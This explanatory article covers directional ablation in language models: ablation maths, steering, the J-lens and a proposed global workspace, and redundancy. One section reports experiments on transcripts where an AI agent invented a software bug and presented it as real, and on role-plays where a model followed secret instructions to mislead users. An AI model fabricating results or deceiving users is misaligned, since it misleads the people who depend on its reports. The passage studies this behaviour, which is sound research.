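# Effects of ablating internal activation directions in large language models

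## What it means to remove a direction from a model's activations

Directional ablation is an experimental technique for studying large language models. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A researcher who suspects that a direction matters for some ability can remove it from the internal state as the model runs, then check whether the model still has the ability. Neuroscientists use similar reasoning in lesion studies, where they infer the function of a brain region from what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to it.

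### The residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 8,192 entries and passes through 80 layers. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

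Each layer writes twice, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets out in a single equation:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network inside each layer) works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector already at that position. Information from an early layer therefore stays available to later layers unless one in between cancels it, and any later layer can add back information that an experimenter has removed.

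*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example of how information moves between positions in the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two names into a representation of the person. That representation triggers associations stored in the MLP's weights, including that he plays basketball. Another attention head carries the result to the last position, where the model needs it to predict the next word.

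### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual account of how a list of 8,192 numbers can encode a concept such as "plays basketball". It extends an observation about word vectors to the internal states of language models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the observation that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so one offset seems to represent gender across different words. In the version of the hypothesis in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives the testable consequence that the component of the state along a concept's direction should rise steadily with the presence of that concept in the text. Beckmann compares this component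 to a slider that the layers push up or down as the model processes the text.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) lists colour, sentiment, space and time among the concepts for which researchers have found geometric structure. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Models appear to use these to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Nearly perpendicular directions still overlap slightly, so ablating one concept's direction also removes a little of others.

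*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why a direction learned in one context can fail in another. The direction may reflect features that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts. One of their test cases is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, in short phrases such as "The grandfather" and in longer ones with a relative clause. An ablation may therefore have no effect because the experimenter removed the wrong vector.

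### Finding a direction

There are three common recipes. The simplest takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of the difference makes v a unit vector. Because v also reflects any other difference between the two sets, the choice of texts matters a lot. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction by contrasting sentences about pain with control sentences about fear, anger, bad news and harmless bodily sensations, so that the subtraction would cancel whatever pain shares with those. They then removed from the result the main axes along which the control sentences varied.

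A second method trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activation. For logistic regression, the predicted probability is σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the direction is the learned weight vector w, scaled to unit length. A third method uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) takes its directions directly from that dictionary. Human-readable labels for the entries can mislead. Tagliabue and colleagues examined 110 entries that responded to their pain sentences and found none that reliably tracked pain.

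None of these methods shows that the model uses the direction; testing whether the information drives behaviour requires changing it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests with a slightly objectionable premise. The model answered some and responded to 42 with a clarifying question. A probe on its residual stream, read just before the reply began, predicted which would happen with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe on a much smaller model, which had never produced these replies, reached 0.72 on the same task, because some requests were more ambiguous than others and any competent model represents ambiguity.

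### The ablation formula

Let h be an activation and v a unit vector. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Directional ablation subtracts that component:

h' = h − (h·v)v

An example in three dimensions shows the operation at work. Take h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then:

- h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6
- (h·v)v = (1.56, 2.08, 0)
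- h' = (1.44, −1.08, 2)

As a check, h'·v = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so a later layer that projects h' onto v gets zero. The vector's squared length has fallen from 14 to 7.24, a loss of 6.76, or about 48%. That share is unrealistically large. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/8,192 of an activation's squared length, and even a meaningful direction usually carries a modest fraction.

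The third coordinate is unchanged because v has no component along it, and this selectivity is the appeal of the method. Later steps in the model can still change that coordinate, however. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives transformer equations for the GPT-2 and Pythia models that include a normalisation step before every attention and MLP block, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Removing a large component therefore amplifies whatever remains. If such a step stretched h' back to the original length of h, the third coordinate would grow from 2 to about 2.78.

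### Several directions at once

A concept may occupy more than one direction, or an experimenter may want to remove several concepts together. If the directions are perpendicular, the experimenter can apply the formula to each in turn. If they overlap, removing one can partly undo the removal of another. In the example, a second direction u = (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with v. Removing v gives (1.44, −1.08, 2) as before, and then removing u gives (0, −1.08, 2), which has a component of −0.864 along v. Measuring both components on the original h and subtracting them together is worse, because it subtracts the shared part twice. The result is (−1.56, −1.08, 2), which has a component of −1.8 along v.

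The remedy is to replace the overlapping directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space. Keep q₁ = v. Subtract from u its component along v and rescale what is left to length 1, which gives q₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0). Then:

h' = h − (h·q₁)q₁ − (h·q₂)q₂ = (0, 0, 2)

After joint removal, nothing remains along v, u, or any mixture of the two. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) use a standard routine, the QR decomposition, to make the directions perpendicular before subtracting anything. This is relevant to the J-lens vectors in the next section, which outnumber the dimensions of the stream and so must overlap. Joint removal also takes more away, in this case 71% of the squared length rather than 48%, which makes damage harder to attribute to any one concept.

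### One layer or all of them

If an experimenter removes v only at layer 20, layer 21 can write it back. An attention head may copy the same information from a token position where it survived, or an MLP may recompute it from other features of the text. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali took a direction found at layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which studies how models represent true and false statements, also applies the formula at every layer and token position. Work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 made this procedure common.

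A fixed vector probably doesn't mean the same thing at every layer of a model, though removing it from all of them assumes that it does. Kocielnik and colleagues compared directions for risk-taking across the layers of four open models. Directions two layers apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular), and the similarity between directions eight layers apart was close to that of random vectors. A vector that represents a concept at layer 40 may therefore represent something else at layer 10, and removing it there may do unrelated harm.

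Using a separate vector for each layer avoids that problem but can leave much of the component in place. When Tagliabue and colleagues did this, the component fell by only about 40%, because the direction they removed at each layer no longer matched the one they measured. Removing a single fixed direction through the model's weights brought the component to zero at every layer. As a compromise, they also stacked the vectors from a band of layers and removed the subspace that captured most of them, which brought the component close to zero. Before interpreting the effects of any ablation, it seems sensible to ask whether the experimenter checked that the component was gone.

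### Other ways to intervene

**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activation: h' = h + αv. This change is the same size whatever the activation, while ablation removes only the component already present along v. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali ran both. As the steering strength rose from −12 to +12, the share of 50 test requests that Llama answered with a clarifying question rose from 0% to 86%. Ablation cut the count from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Strong negative steering suppressed the behaviour more completely than ablation did, which is unsurprising because subtracting a fixed amount can push the component past zero.

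**Switching off a head or neuron** deletes everything that component writes. This is the right way to find out which component does a job. In an experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), adding a vector at layer 8 of a model raised the word "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among candidate next words. With a single layer-10 neuron switched off, the same vector raised the word only from 981 to 869, so about 90% of the effect had passed through that neuron. But switching off a head can remove too much, because a component often writes several concepts, and at the same time too little, because other components often write the same concept. Stoehr and colleagues generalise the operation by multiplying each component's output by a learned number, where zero switches the component off.

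**Mean ablation** replaces the component along v with its average over many texts, which removes what is specific to the current text and keeps the typical level. This avoids a problem with setting the component to zero. If the component is about 2 on nearly all text, zero is an abnormal value and may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers apply mean ablation to the whole output of an attention head as well as to a single direction. Karlekar and colleagues write one equation that covers all these interventions. They measure the component relative to a constant baseline, then move it to a chosen value, which may be zero, a rescaled value, or the value from a different text.

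The table applies these operations to the running example.

| Operation on h = (3, 1, 2) | Result | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 |
| Directional ablation | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | 0 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (4.2, 2.6, 2) | 4.6 |
| Steering with α = −2 | (1.8, −0.6, 2) | 0.6 |
| Setting the component to an average of 2 | (2.64, 0.52, 2) | 2 |
| Switching off a head that had added (1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 2) | 1.6 |

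Editing the weights produces the same result as ablation. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so if no contribution has a component along v, the sum has none either. Tagliabue and colleagues project v out of each matrix that needs the edit, namely the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention heads and MLPs. The altered model then needs no intervention while it runs, but the change affects every prompt and every token. A run-time ablation can target particular positions and be turned off.

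### Three abilities to test

**Factual recall** is the retrieval of information stored in the weights. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to produce "Paris", which is not in the prompt. This tests recall only if the prompt does not supply an answer. Stoehr and colleagues deliberately supply a false one, stating that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asking for the capital of Germany. A model can reply "Berlin" from its weights or "Paris" from the prompt, and an intervention can make one answer more likely without changing the stored fact.

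**Multi-step reasoning** here means answering a multi-hop question, one whose answer depends on an intermediate fact that the prompt doesn't state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model must get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight without writing "spider". Both steps are matters of fact, but the task differs from recall because the model must hold the result of one step internally and use it in the next. A model that can write out its working has less need to do this, so most of the relevant tests require an immediate answer.

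**Empathetic response** is the hardest of the three to define. The term describes the text of the reply, not whether the model feels anything. If someone writes that their father died last week and that they cannot face clearing out his flat, a good reply acknowledges the loss and responds to their situation, while a poor one might offer a checklist for disposing of furniture. There is no single correct reply to compare against, so researchers rely on raters, often other language models. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) looks for separate directions for facets such as Recognition and Resonance, and scores replies with both GPT-4o and a dedicated classifier.

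### Competing views

Researchers disagree about what ablation results show. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, flexible reasoning depends on J-lens vectors, directions that each dispose the model to say a particular token. There is one such vector for each token in the vocabulary, but typically only about 25 are active at any one position and layer, and more routine processing largely does not depend on them. If this is right, a model with its most active J-lens vectors removed should fail two-hop questions but still be able to name the capital of France. Others hold that models spread each function over many directions and components, and that self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for a loss, can hide the importance of whatever the experimenter removed. Sceptics of the method argue that any sufficiently large disturbance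 harms a model and that demanding tasks tend to fail before easy ones, so without suitable control conditions, researchers can mistake general damage for the loss of a specific ability.

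## The case that a small set of directions carries flexible thought

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that flexible reasoning depends on J-lens vectors. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also used the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

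### How the J-lens works

For every token in the model's vocabulary and every layer, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later in the text. Researchers don't have to choose a concept first, as they do when they contrast two sets of texts or train a probe.

The derivation starts with an activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, its effect is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it. This matrix is the Jacobian:

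∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of h.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to voice a concept with whatever that concept is doing in that prompt. In the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" also makes the model more likely to say "eight", but only because the question is about legs. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over all starting positions, all later positions, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data:

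J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

The last step uses the model's own final matrix, called the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Sorting these probabilities gives a ranked list of words for any activation. The J-lens vector for a token is that token's row in the product W J(ℓ).

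A small example shows why the Jacobian is needed. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the later layers, on average, swap them, so that J(ℓ) has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web", the J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "web". Without rescaling, the J-lens gives the activation h = (0.2, 3) a score of 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "web". Applying the unembedding matrix directly to h would reverse the ranking, because that calculation leaves out the swap.

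That direct application is an older method called the logit lens. It works well in late layers, where little processing remains, and poorly in early ones. A third method, the tuned lens, trains a separate map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six sets of prompts whose unspoken intermediate concept they knew in advance. The J-lens recovered that concept most reliably on every set. On multi-hop questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the concept changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The tuned lens tended to show the answer but not the steps before it.

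The method also runs on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed nothing about spiders until after layer 26. This advantage may not hold for very small models. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on two GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters.

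### The J-space and its size

J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combining enough of them may reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that can be reproduced by combining only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients.

Each choice of 25 vectors defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of all such cones, not a subspace that a fixed projection can remove. Every activation splits into a J-space component, which is the nearest point in that union, and a remainder. A different handful of vectors is active at each token position, so ablating the J-space requires choosing the directions anew at each position.

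To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active, the researchers added them to a reconstruction of the activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The median count was close to zero in the early layers and levelled off at about 25 in the middle ones. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation in the residual stream lies elsewhere, much of it in features for syntax and bookkeeping. As Hugging Face points out, the 10% figure does not mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

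Twenty-five active vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Sonnet 4.5 read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at once across all the relevant layers, and only one or two at any single layer.

The relevant layers run from about 38 to 92, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Readouts from layers before this range are mostly noise, and those from layers after it switch to the token the model is about to produce. Within the range, the same concept often stays at the top of the readout over several neighbouring tokens, as one would expect if the model were maintaining that concept.

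The model's weights seem to partly explain how such a small component can have large effects. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to roughly ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one token position to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads in those layers that did this best, then inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. On ordinary text, however, switching off the specialised heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

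### Exchanging one concept for another

A failure after ablation could have many causes, so the main experiments swap one concept for another and check whether the model gives the specific wrong answer that the new concept implies. Random damage to the model is unlikely to produce that answer.

Let s be the J-lens vector for the original concept and r the one for its replacement. The researchers work out how much of each is in the activation, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else alone:

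h' = h + (a − b)(r − s)

Here a and b are the amounts of s and r that together best reproduce h. They differ from the dot products of h with s and r because the two vectors overlap. For example, with h = (3, 1, 2) from the previous section, s = (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", the amounts are a = 2.25 and b = 1.25, since 2.25s + 1.25r = (3, 1, 0). Exchanging them gives h' = (2.6, 1.8, 2). The third coordinate is unchanged because it is zero in both s and r.

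In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the top answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. The method selects J-lens vectors for their influence on a model's words, so an effect on the output would not by itself show that the model reasons with them. But the method selected the "ant" vector for making the model say "ant", and here it made the model say "6". Some later part of the model must have taken the concept of an ant as its input and looked up the number of legs.

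Similar exchanges also changed other kinds of unspoken steps. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. When the model was asked for the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", exchanging the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

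Gurnee and colleagues measured how often this works on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true intermediate in each with a random one from the same category. They counted an exchange as a success only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top answer. The success rate was 54% for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the vectors for intermediates, such as "spider", took effect earlier than exchanging the vectors for answers, such as "eight", by a median of about 17 points on the 100-point layer scale. The model was apparently using the intermediate before it had computed the answer. If exchanging the intermediates worked only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "eight", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

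### The J-space part of a concept against the rest

These results don't show whether the J-space is special, because a model might represent "spider" in many directions at once, any of which could redirect the answer. The researchers tested this by building a representation of each intermediate without the J-lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance.

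They then repeated the exchange on 90 two-hop questions:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of each concept's representation | 61% |
| Remainder of each representation | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

In the most informative condition, shown in the bottom row, the researchers held the concept's J-space content at its values from an undisturbed run, so that later layers could not write the replacement concept into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect. The remainder had apparently worked by causing later layers to rebuild the new concept in the J-space, which the model then used in its reasoning.

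In a parallel test of verbal report, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as sports, and the researchers swapped it for another before the model named it. Swapping the J-space parts put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. The researchers scaled every change in this test to the same size, so the difference cannot come from one part's change being larger than the other's.

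### One concept, many uses

If the J-space is a shared store, the same swap should work whatever question the model is answering. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answer for the capital from Paris to Beijing, for the language from French to Chinese, and for the continent from Europe to Asia. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in only 76. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101.

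At ordinary strength, exchanging one country for another worked in 42 of 48 cases, but exchanging one number for another failed in all 48. Exchanges tended to fail when the J-lens vector for the original concept was only weakly active before the exchange. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them within it in a form that the vectors for number tokens do not match. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

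Asking for the capital of France is a one-step recall question, and Gurnee and colleagues class one-step recall among the tasks that a model can do without the J-space. Exchanging concepts in the J-space can still change the answer, because an inserted concept can override information that the model would otherwise get by another route. Like steering, an exchange shows only that the J-space can influence an answer, not that the answer depends on it.

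The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging 21 for 63 led to the answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while exchanging 42 for 63 led to 70, which is 63 + 7, so the effect of 63 depended on which step's result it replaced. But exchanging the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space, although the later steps used values held there.

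### Tasks that ignore the exchange

The most direct evidence for a division of labour comes from tasks that use the same information differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never named, then swapped that language for another in the J-space while the model processed the question. In a companion experiment, they used passages with regular line breaks. Models learn to break lines at about the right width, which requires some running count of characters. The swap replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties.

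| Task | Concept visible in the J-lens? | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
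| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | F | S |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | No | Breaks near the right width | No change |

The pattern was consistent across eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. The model's answers changed to match the exchange when it had to name the hidden property or use it to work out something else, but the exchange had no effect when the model only had to continue the text. The model also still detected a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage, even though the exchange had replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

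In the language experiment, the exchange covered the question but not the passage, so the model's activations at the passage still held intact information about Spanish. The model could have used that information to continue the passage, but it could also have used it to answer the questions about authors and currencies, and those answers changed. The line-length experiment rules out this possibility by making the exchange at every position, though its result for ordinary continuation is weaker evidence than it seems. The line breaks stayed put, as expected, because no numbers appeared in the J-lens during that task and there was nothing to exchange. The result does show that the model can keep a usable count entirely outside the J-space and bring it in when a question requires it.

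### Removing the J-space

The ablation applies the same idea to everything in the J-space at once. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model normally and note its ten most likely output tokens.
2. Run it again. At each token position, in each layer of a chosen band, find the ten most active J-lens vectors.
3. Leave alone any vector whose token was among the ten likely outputs.
4. Set the activation's component along each of the others to zero, and let the model continue.

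J-lens vectors overlap, so bringing all these components to zero requires the joint removal described in the previous section. The light, medium and heavy ablations differ only in how many layers they cover. For comparison, the researchers also removed random directions from the layers covered by the medium ablation. This comparison does not match the amount removed, because ten random directions would normally account for far less of an activation than the ten most active J-lens vectors.

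The exemption in step 3 means that the ablation mainly targets concepts the model is using but not about to say, such as "spider". Without it, the ablation might stop a model from saying "eight" simply by deleting the word "eight", which would not be evidence about reasoning. But the exemption also protects ordinary text prediction, which depends mostly on the likely next words, so some of the difference in how ablation affects reasoning and fluent writing may come from the procedure.

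Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Results on a set of fourteen tasks showed a broadly similar division, although performance also fell on some recall tasks. The ablated model also described experiences in flatter, more mechanical language.

On ordinary documents, the ablation disturbed next-token predictions far less at most positions than it did on two-hop questions. The exceptions tended to be places where a good prediction depended on something the model had inferred about the context. In one passage, the intact model's prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, the model's continuation was still fluent and plausible, but it suited botanical writing in general and did not reflect the botanist's nationality.

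Gurnee and colleagues also ran a narrower ablation that separates two uses of a single concept. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different country. Over 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector from layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect on the model's ability to name the concept when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say the concept when asked for a different one. Suppressing another concept from the same category by an equal amount had a much smaller effect. Removing the implied concept's vector from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction. The J-space thus seems to help the model withhold a word in its early layers and say it in its later ones.

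### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons silently with the directions it uses for speech, then training that changes what it would say about a situation should also change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through various tasks, added a request to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections that applied Anthropic's ethical principles to the task.

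The test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model then had to write a progress report, without being asked to reflect. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real, its average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model's score at 0.25, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

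A second test, with 100 role-plays in which the model had secret instructions to mislead users, gave less clear results. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it only to 0.23. Ablation also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of what the training taught must lie outside the ablated directions, and those directions were already reducing deception before the training.

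### Global workspace theory

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trace the idea to the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed it in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or reason with it. The workspace has a small capacity, which is why someone concentrating on one thing can fail to notice another in plain sight. Information also enters abruptly: as a faint image becomes stronger, brain activity jumps at a threshold rather than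 rising smoothly, an effect called ignition.

The J-space resembles this workspace in its limited capacity, its wide connections and its role in report and reasoning. There is also some evidence for ignition. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' names and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This measurement does not use the J-lens, so it independently supports the idea that something changes at that depth.

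Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark finding for consciousness research, but they also list ways it differs from the human workspace. Loops of activity between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. Twenty-five active concepts would also be many more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory, though overlap among the twenty-five concepts narrows the gap.

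In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that some representations in these models are unusually available for report and reasoning, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether these representations form a single system, with shared rules for what gets in and what happens next. Different J-lens vectors might become influential through separate mechanisms and have little in common beyond the method that found them. If so, removing the J-space would disable a collection of separate functions rather than one faculty of reasoning.

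### Limits of the claim

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude reproduces the architecture of the brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also says the results cannot settle whether Claude feels anything. The experiments support a claim about particular tasks, which is narrower than the summary's statement that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" after the ablation.

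The best-understood limit is that the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept such as photosynthesis shows up as the fragment "phot", if at all. On 126 multi-hop questions, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate concept as the number of tokens in the concept's name increased. The researchers built an alternative, the template lens, by averaging the model's activations just before it would say a given word. It worked about equally well for names of any length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of their names did not. A task may therefore survive J-space ablation because the concepts it needs have no single-token name and were never removed.

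The J-lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which concept belongs with which, and the model may represent that structure in a form the method misses. Some readouts make no sense to human readers, and nobody has established why. The researchers also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

The most serious gap in the theory is the lack of a rule for predicting which tasks need the J-space. The paper calls those tasks flexible and the others automatic. Many of its examples were chosen because the distinction seemed clear in advance, but it isn't clear for most tasks of practical interest. The paper suggests that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. But under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks survive J-space ablation would be true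 whatever the experiments found. To be testable, the theory needs a way to classify a task before anyone runs the ablation.

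## The case that functions are spread out and models compensate

If two directions carry the same fact and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the model's output. Suppose a model stores the capital of France as a component a along direction v and a component b along a perpendicular direction u. A later layer reads both and raises the score for "Paris" by a + b, capped at 1. If a and b are each at least 1, the score still rises by 1 after either direction is removed.

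| Direction removed | a | b | Contribution to "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v and u | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating v or u alone has no more effect than ablating a random direction, but ablating both removes the whole contribution. A null result for one direction therefore does not show that the model doesn't use it. Ablating directions in pairs would reveal this redundancy but would miss a fact with three interchangeable copies, and testing every combination of just ten candidate directions would take 1,023 ablations.

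### Concepts that need several directions

A concept can also occupy several directions that each carry different information. If a model places the seven days of the week around a circle, with Monday at angle zero, ablating the vertical direction leaves only each day's horizontal position. Monday keeps a value of its own, but Tuesday now coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Testing only questions about Monday might therefore miss damage that questions about all seven days would reveal. Researchers studying empathetic replies likewise look for separate directions for several facets of empathy.

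Concepts can also be spread across layers. In a blog post, *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, the independent researcher Henry (2026) tracked 17 concepts, including negation and sentiment, through a range of open models. In about 76% of concept-model pairs, the concept formed in more than one region of the network. In GPT-2-XL, removing negation at the layer where it was most distinct left 59% of the separation between negated and other text, while removing it one layer later left 31%. These figures describe the geometry of the activations, not the model's answers, but they suggest that ablating a concept at its most obvious layer can leave much of it in place.

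### Amnesic probing

An older method is meant to remove everything a probe can detect. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied it to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier used.
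3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it scores within a point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

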